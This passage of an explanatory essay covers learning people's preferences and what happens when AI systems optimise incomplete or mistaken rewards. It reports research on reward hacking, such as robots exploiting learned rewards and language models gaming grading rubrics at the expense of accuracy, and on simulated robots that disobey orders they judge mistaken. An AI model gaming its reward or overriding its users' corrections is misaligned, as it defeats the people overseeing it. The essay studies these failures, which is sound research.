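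Researchers first asked 100 people to name four features that an allocation policy morally should consider and four that it should not. The three features named most often were age (80 for, 10 against), health problems linked to behaviour (53 for, 5 against) and general health (44 for, 9 against). Another 289 people then compared patients who differed only in age, drinking and history of skin cancer. They chose a healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank in 94% of the comparisons involving that patient, and a 70-year-old heavy drinker with skin cancer in remission in 6%.

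Most people rejected race as a criterion, and because the profiles left it out, the algorithm couldn't learn a racial bias directly from the choices. (It could still learn one indirectly if a permitted feature, such as drinking, varied with race.)

The list of features is the weak point. Only nine people said a criminal record should count, but Freedman and colleagues suspect far more might have agreed if asked directly. They also gave age as an example, which probably raised the number of people who named it. Since people leave out so much, it would be safer to exclude only the features they explicitly reject. The study also can't show whether anyone's choices contradicted their own principles, since different people did the two tasks.

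People also disagree about how much each permitted feature should count. A follow-up paper, *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020), replaced the single set of weights with a range of preferences learned from people's answers. The algorithm draws from this range each time it needs weights, so it doesn't treat one compromise as everyone's view.

### Votes against refusals

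Sometimes researchers override choices without asking the people who made them. Movva and colleagues used their feature-finding program to look for features that won or lost votes on LMArena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. Responses that refused the user's request won 31 percentage points less often, after adjusting for length. In the pairs where this feature was strongest, the losing response had correctly refused a toxic request, and the winning response often contained unsafe material.

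The researchers reversed the votes on the 1,000 pairs where the feature was strongest and trained a small reward model on the result. Its accuracy on a benchmark's safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. Guessing would score 25%. Its scores on other abilities, such as mathematics and following instructions, didn't change significantly.

The original votes had therefore taught the model to do much worse than chance on safety, and a small correction reversed much of this effect. But nobody asked the voters whether they endorsed their votes. Someone who typed an offensive request to see what would happen may have been glad to get an answer, and might still be glad after thinking about it. The researchers judged that such votes shouldn't determine how a model treats everyone. That is a reasonable safety decision, but it doesn't show that the voters misunderstood their own preferences.

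### When there may be no settled preference

Both positions so far assume that the person has a preference and that either the choice or the statement expresses it. Awad and colleagues suggest instead that the two methods may bring out different parts of preferences that are fragmented and not yet settled.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that this is common in the ratings companies use to train language models. They distinguish four kinds of answer. To see how often each kind occurs when people contradict themselves, they took 44 cases from the PRISM dataset in which one person scored the same chatbot exchange more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale.

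| Kind of answer | Example of one person's scores | Share of the 44 cases | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the person has no real view | 10, 50 and 100 for a routine reply to "Hello" | 57% | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference: the person forms a view on the spot | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 32% | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
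| Measurement artefact: the task went wrong | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the user's message | 9% | Fix the task or screen the annotators |
| Genuine preference, not yet firm | 63 and 85 for agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 2% | Use it for training |

These are shares of the contradictions, not of all ratings, so they don't show that genuine preferences are rare. The categories also depend partly on the researchers' judgment of the content. The researchers count a contradiction as a non-attitude when the exchange gives people nothing to have a preference about, so it isn't surprising that all the contradictions about generic exchanges are in that category.

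Ghafouri's team found stronger evidence in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a request is. One person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of the same request. Across pairs of requests with the same meaning, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

The less consistent half of the annotators also rated requests about 13 points less harmful on average, and removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests. This doesn't prove that the remaining annotators' verdicts were better. Someone who rates every request 100 is perfectly consistent, which may account for part of the pattern. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether such filtering improves reward models.

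They think some variation is informative. Someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has, in their view, a weak preference that a model can reasonably learn from. The mug's owner may likewise mildly prefer speed except when the toddler is nearby. But if the owner's answers and choices both change with the wording of the question, the robot has little reason to follow either, and would do better to ask again in another way.

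The questions can also lead people to form a view. During the kidney interviews by Keswani and colleagues, 4 of the 20 participants changed opinions they had already expressed, and 6 were unsure of some judgments. A robot that asks its owner to explain a choice may record the first version of a view the owner is still working out.

### Showing people the conflict

The most direct way to tell whether a stated feature is a mistake or a value the person endorses is to show them where it disagrees with their choice and ask which they stand by. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, came close to this with people involved in a food charity that matches donations to organisations in need. Each participant built two scoring formulas, one fitted to their choices between possible recipients and one in which they assigned points to each feature themselves.

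Fifteen participants then saw both formulas as unlabelled graphs. From 50 new comparisons, a researcher went through every case where the formulas' predictions differed from each other or from the participant's choice. Ten participants kept the formula fitted to their choices and five kept the one they had written. Four of those five said that their own formula better weighed what mattered and screened out what didn't. The fitted formulas had learned rules they disagreed with, such as giving more points to larger organisations.

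The fifth participant preferred his own formula even though it predicted 76% of his new choices and the fitted one predicted 90%. He thought policy should rest on principles, not case-by-case decisions. One administrator had given priority to poverty and income when assigning points, but travel time dominated her choices. She called the formula from her points idealistic and kept the fitted one, because travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice.

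The ten-to-five split probably overstates support for choices. Many participants had answered more comparisons after writing their own formula, so the fitted one reflected their latest thinking. The study does show that people differ in which source they prefer, even when they can examine both.

Economists have run larger experiments on gambles, where the conflict is between a choice and a general rule. In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022), people first said whether they wanted their choices to obey rules such as transitivity, and about 85% did. These people then broke the rules about as often as people who had not endorsed them. When they saw the conflict, they changed the choice in 47% of cases, gave up the rule in 13%, and kept both in just over a third.

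People may revise a choice just because the researcher seems to expect it. To check for this, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, also asked students to reconsider choices that were already consistent. The students revised only 1.9% of those, compared with 46% of the inconsistent ones, so they weren't changing answers just because someone had asked. But students who wanted to look consistent would have done the same.

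A later experiment reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) removed the absurd rules that Nielsen and Rehbeck had included as controls, because these might have made the sensible rules look more attractive. They also used gambles in which people could have a good reason to break a rule, such as avoiding regret. Of the violations the researchers could clearly classify, about 70% were intentional and 30% were mistakes. After reconsidering, the students in Benjamin's study followed every rule more closely except one, which also involved regret. People seem to readily correct what looks like a slip, but stand by a choice when they had a reason that the rule leaves out.

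The robot could replay the paths for the mug's owner and show the answer "speed" beside the owner's later choices. It should show the actual choices, not its estimate of the owner's weights, because people sometimes defend choices they never made. The owner should be able to withdraw the answer, reject the choices or keep both, and the robot could ask again on another day to see whether the owner decides the same way.

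If the owner says speed wasn't the problem, their answer was a mistaken report. If they say the robot should go slowly however impatient they get, going slowly is a value they endorse, and the robot should stop learning the opposite from their rushed choices. An owner who stands by both the answer and the choices may have a reason the robot can't yet represent, such as wanting it to hurry only when the toddler is out of the room.

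## What happens when a system optimises a mistaken feature answer

If nobody catches a wrong feature answer, it becomes part of the reward function, and the robot searches for the path with the highest reward. That path may be unlike any the owner has compared, so following it can do far more harm than one would expect from how well the robot has predicted the owner's choices.

### Accurate predictions and bad behaviour

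Tien and colleagues' feeding robot moved its spoon past the person's mouth. Their robot for scratching an itch on someone's arm did worse. Its learned reward predicted 92.8% of new comparisons correctly, but a robot trained on that reward succeeded 1.3% of the time, compared with 97% for a robot trained on the true reward. The learned reward also scored the failing robot's movements above the successful robot's, so the reward was at fault, not the search.

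Another robot had to touch a target with its arm. Its learned reward correctly ranked a folded arm below one that reached the target, and it got 96.6% of test comparisons right. But fast-moving joints were weakly correlated with high reward in the examples, so the learned reward slightly favoured speed. The robot learned to fold its arm and spin much faster than anything in the examples, which earned a far higher score than touching the target.

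Test accuracy measures how often a reward function is right about options like the ones people compared. An optimiser searches for the option with the highest score, so it tends to find options that the reward function overrates.

### Distance and speed on one budget

Suppose that the mug's distance from the laptop, *d*, competes with its speed, *v*, because a detour takes time. The most the robot can achieve is *d* + *v* = 1, and a clumsy path achieves less. The true value of a path to its owner is:

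value = 3√*d* + 0.5√*v*

Because of the square roots, each extra bit of distance or speed adds less value than the one before. The best path has a distance of 0.97 and a speed of 0.03, and its value is 3.04. If the owner says only speed matters, the robot puts the whole budget into speed, and the path's value is 0.5.

The owner's comparisons might not reveal this problem. Suppose each path the owner compared had a distance value equal to its speed value, ranging from 0.1 for the worst path to 0.5 for the best. A robot that cared only about speed would rank every pair correctly, because the faster path was always farther from the laptop too. Yet even the worst of these paths is worth 1.11, more than twice as much as the path the robot would choose on its own.

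Keeping some weight on distance helps. In this table, the robot knows about the square roots and has only the weights wrong:

| Robot's weight on distance, relative to speed | Distance chosen | Speed chosen | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| A tenth as much | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Half as much | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.79 |
| Equal | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.47 |
| Six times as much (correct) | 0.97 | 0.03 | 3.04 |
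| All of it | 1 | 0 | 3.00 |

Forgetting speed costs the owner almost nothing, while forgetting the laptop costs most of the value.

The benefit of a small weight also depends on the square roots. Most preference learners use a plain weighted sum of features. With half as much weight on distance as on speed, each unit of the budget would add 0.5 to that sum if spent on distance and 1 if spent on speed, so the robot would still spend everything on speed. A looser prior helps such a robot only if further answers raise the weight on distance above the weight on speed.

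### The theorem about omitted attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general version of this result. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but the robot's reward includes only some of them. The assumptions are that the person always wants more of every attribute, that limited resources force trade-offs between attributes, and that each attribute has a lowest possible value. The robot keeps optimising until its reward is as high as possible.

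The first result is that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its reward is at its lowest value. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on an attribute that its reward includes, and score higher, so it wouldn't have settled.

Optimising an incomplete reward isn't always a disaster, as the last row of the table shows. The main theorem identifies when it is. It assumes that, for every level of value *u*, however low, the achievable states worth at least *u* to the person form a closed and bounded set. Optimising any incomplete reward then eventually brings the person's value down to any chosen *u* or below, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Roughly, the assumption means that changing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or undesirable.

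The proof uses the same exchange. It starts from the state that scores highest under the robot's reward among the achievable states worth at least *u*. Moving a little from an omitted attribute to a listed one raises the score further. A robot that optimises thoroughly will therefore eventually exceed the starting state's score, which it can do only in a state worth less than *u*.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but reward only the first two. Total value rises at first, then levels off and falls. This happens whichever two attributes the designers choose to reward, so an early improvement doesn't show that the chosen pair is good enough.

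Diminishing returns usually satisfy the theorem's condition. If the true value were a plain weighted sum with a fixed budget, a robot rewarded only for the most valuable attribute could do well indefinitely. The theorem also allows losses of any size, whereas the distance between a mug and a laptop can't fall below zero. A robot that picks from twenty ready-made paths may never optimise far enough to do serious damage. The theorem applies best when a powerful optimiser has many options and the features compete.

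### How the three errors do harm

When people name a salient feature that didn't matter to them, the robot wastes resources on it. Suppose the mug's owner praises a path's graceful curves, which use up the same budget but are worth nothing to the owner. If the robot gives curves the same weight as distance and gets the other weights right, the path's value to the owner falls from 3.04 to 2.17, but the robot still stays well away from the laptop.

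The harm can be greater if the named feature is only a means to something else. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), even a slight reward for reaching an intermediate step can make it optimal to stay there and never go on to the goal. An owner who names slowness because they want a dry desk could end up with a robot that barely moves.

Omitting a feature does harm because the robot sacrifices it to gain something else. Tien's team trained the feeding robot on preferences that depended partly on what happened to the food, but left information about the food out of the learned reward's inputs. The robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food. It succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the reward included the food's position as an input.

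A robot that misreads a word pursues the wrong target. If the owner's "too close" refers to the closest approach but the robot measures average distance, it could keep the mug a metre away for 95% of the route and pass it directly over the laptop for the rest. The average distance would be 95 centimetres, which is very good by the robot's measure. If the owner complained again that the mug came too close, the robot would raise the average further.

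### Language models trained on written criteria

The best recent evidence about optimising a list of reasons comes from language models. A *rubric* is a written list of criteria for a good answer, such as "mentions possible side effects". Another model, the judge, checks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share it meets. This often works. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) found that training on rubrics produced significantly better models than training on overall ratings.

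But models can also satisfy the rubric while getting worse in other ways. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to answer medical questions, then had three larger models compare its answers with those it gave before training. The larger models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they were given the rubric, but preferred its earlier answers on 78.4% when they were not.

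On scales from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should contain, and only 9% was on errors or content to avoid. Listing facts that belong in an answer is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead or ramble. But the team ran each training setup only once, and its evidence that the rubrics' gaps caused the decline is correlational.

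*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports an even larger drop. Training raised a model's score on the listed kind of criteria from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on doctor-written criteria left out of the training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When given the prompt "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case. One of these was not to bury the referral in verbose text.

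The researchers attribute much of the problem to adding up the criteria, which lets a model make up for missing the crucial advice by mentioning several easy things. Before any training, naming one more relevant item in an answer raised its reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. When the researchers grouped the same criteria so that a group counted only if the answer met every criterion in it, the doctors' score recovered to 34.9.

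Adding up scores from separate groups of criteria can't explain the whole loss. When the researchers merged all the criteria into a single group, leaving nothing to add, the doctors' score still reached only 36.9. Part of the remaining loss probably comes from what the criteria leave out. The problem also varies by subject. The corresponding scores fell by 11.2 points in science and 7.1 in dialogue but rose by 16.0 in writing, where judges without a rubric also preferred the trained model almost every time. The researchers don't know why writing was different.

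A model can also learn to appear to meet the listed criteria. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a weaker judge to supply the reward and a stronger one to check the results. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% after 240 training steps and then declined, while the weaker judge's score kept rising, to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak. Leaving out a random half of the criteria at each step reduced that fall to about 16 points, perhaps because the model could no longer rely on the same trick every time.

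Some of the training judge's mistakes resemble misread words. Mahmoud and colleagues classified more than 53,000 criteria that the judge had accepted and all three stronger models had rejected. In 29% of them, the judge had accepted a related idea, or just the right general topic, in place of what the criterion required.

These experiments differ from asking one person for reasons, because nobody in them was explaining a choice. The rubrics came mostly from automated methods and were long, with about 26 criteria per question in the sample that Mahmoud's team analysed. Models also did most of the judging. The results therefore show what happens when a system optimises an incomplete list, but not how often people's own answers are incomplete. A household robot would usually have a shorter list, which makes omissions more likely. But unlike the language models, which had only the rubric, it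 would also have the owner's choices, and these can put weight on features the owner never named.

### Using the answer as soft evidence

Designers can reply that a robot doesn't have to assume any answer is correct. In Basu's simulations, the program performed about as well with comparisons and feature answers as with comparisons alone, even when the feature answers were random.

In the budget example, this protection weakens as the robot gives the wrong kind of owner a higher probability. Suppose the robot considers two kinds of owner, one with the true weights and one who cares only about speed, with a weight of 3. It chooses the path with the highest average reward, weighted by the probability of each kind of owner. If it thinks the two are equally likely, the path it chooses has a true value of 2.33. If it gives the wrong owner a probability of 90%, the value falls to 0.82, and at 99%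 it falls to 0.53.

Soft evidence therefore limits the damage while the robot is still uncertain about which feature matters. A few wrong answers of the same kind can make it confident in the wrong feature, and the owner's choices won't correct the mistake if distance and speed always varied together.

### Watching the robot and correcting it

An owner who sees the mug pass close to the laptop can object. Omissions become easier to notice as the robot acts on them. When distance and speed are both 0.5, a small increase in distance is worth six times as much to the owner as an equal increase in speed. Once distance has fallen to 0.1 and speed has risen to 0.9, it is worth 18 times as much.

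Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that corrections can work even if the person can never list everything they care about. At each update, the person rewards the attributes that currently matter most to them, relative to the resources those attributes use. Value then rises steadily until the most important attributes all matter equally, provided that the robot wastes no resources and changes the world only slightly between updates. If the robot can waste resources, the person can guarantee only that they avoid a loss, by switching it off immediately.

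These conditions don't hold when harm is sudden or hard to see. Spilling coffee takes a second, and an owner in another room can't object in time. People also have to recognise which feature has got worse, which is the same kind of judgment that produced the wrong answer.

Another safeguard is for the robot to leave unchanged everything its reward doesn't mention. If it starts with a distance and speed of 0.3 each and may only raise speed, it can reach a speed of 0.7. The path's value then rises slightly, from 1.92 to 2.06, and the laptop is no worse off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this is hard in practice because the robot would have to protect many attributes that nobody has listed.

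Corrections can also fail because the robot misinterprets them. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) simulated robots that learn a person's preferences from orders and disobey orders that seem to be mistakes. With the right features, these robots did better than one that always obeyed, because people sometimes give bad orders. But when they lacked features the person cared about, they disobeyed too often and could do worse than the obedient robot. Extra, irrelevant features did much less harm. A robot with no feature for distance from the laptop could likewise treat "go around" as a mistake and ignore it.

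Milli and colleagues suggest a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders unconditionally and checks whether it could have explained each order taken by itself. If it often couldn't, it probably lacks a feature and should keep obeying. In their simulations, the test helped robots with missing features without making robots with the right features perform worse.

### Treating a stated reward as evidence

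Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, go further and treat an entire reward function written by a designer as evidence of what the designer wants. In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks about lava, because there is none where she tests the robot. Any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour there, so the robot shouldn't trust the weight it has. The method assumes that designers tend to choose reward functions that work well where they test them:

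P(stated reward, given the true reward) ∝ e^(β × true reward earned in the test setting by following the stated one)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β again measures how reliable the person is. The robot uses this formula to calculate which true rewards are probable, and draws a sample of them. It then chooses the path that does best under the least favourable reward in the sample. In simulated maps that were 5% lava, this cautious robot reliably avoided the lava when it had a feature for lava, while a robot that took the stated reward literally often drove through. The cautious robot also avoided lava without such a feature when it worked from raw measurements. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target, which misled the literal robot, and the labels made it harder for the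 cautious robot to work out which true rewards were probable.

This kind of caution would help with the mug. In the budget example, a robot that prepares for the worse of the two possible owners chooses a distance of 0.41 and gets a true value of 2.30. It makes the same choice whether it assigns the wrong owner a probability of 50% or 99%, as long as the true weights remain in its sample. This assumes that the two owners' rewards are on the same scale. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot's behaviour depends on the reference point it uses to compare rewards.

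But their central assumption doesn't suit feature answers very well. Alice tested her reward function and saw the robot behave well, whereas an owner who says "speed" hasn't seen what the robot will do with that answer. If the laptop's distance did vary in the paths and the owner overlooked it, the robot would treat the answer as though the owner had tested it. The assumption would be more reasonable if the robot showed the owner its new planned path before moving.

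Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge other limits. A cautious robot avoids unfamiliar good things as well as bad ones, so it would pass up an unexpected pot of gold. It also needs to consider some reward close to the true one, which it can't do if the owner cares about tilt and the robot has no way to represent it. The method also assumes that errors are independent, so it makes no allowance for an owner who habitually names whatever is easiest to notice.

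A robot can reduce its excess caution by asking more questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Alice, who sets up a program to buy plane tickets. She would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid an overnight flight, but she forgets to mention overnight flights because the program never picks one while she is testing it. Its choice of a $7 nonstop daytime flight gives it no information about how she feels about flying overnight. The program asks her to choose between two reward functions, one that would lead it to buy a $6 overnight flight and one that would lead it to buy an $8 daytime flight, and learns from her answer that she dislikes overnight flights.

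In simulations, asking a few small questions like this led to better decisions in new situations than the original method did. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) extends the approach to features that the robot first meets after its release, and makes the robot plan cautiously while it is still asking about them. Mindermann's team simulated the people who answered, so its results don't show how well a real Alice would answer. She would at least be judging a flight the program might buy, which is easier than remembering every feature she cares about.
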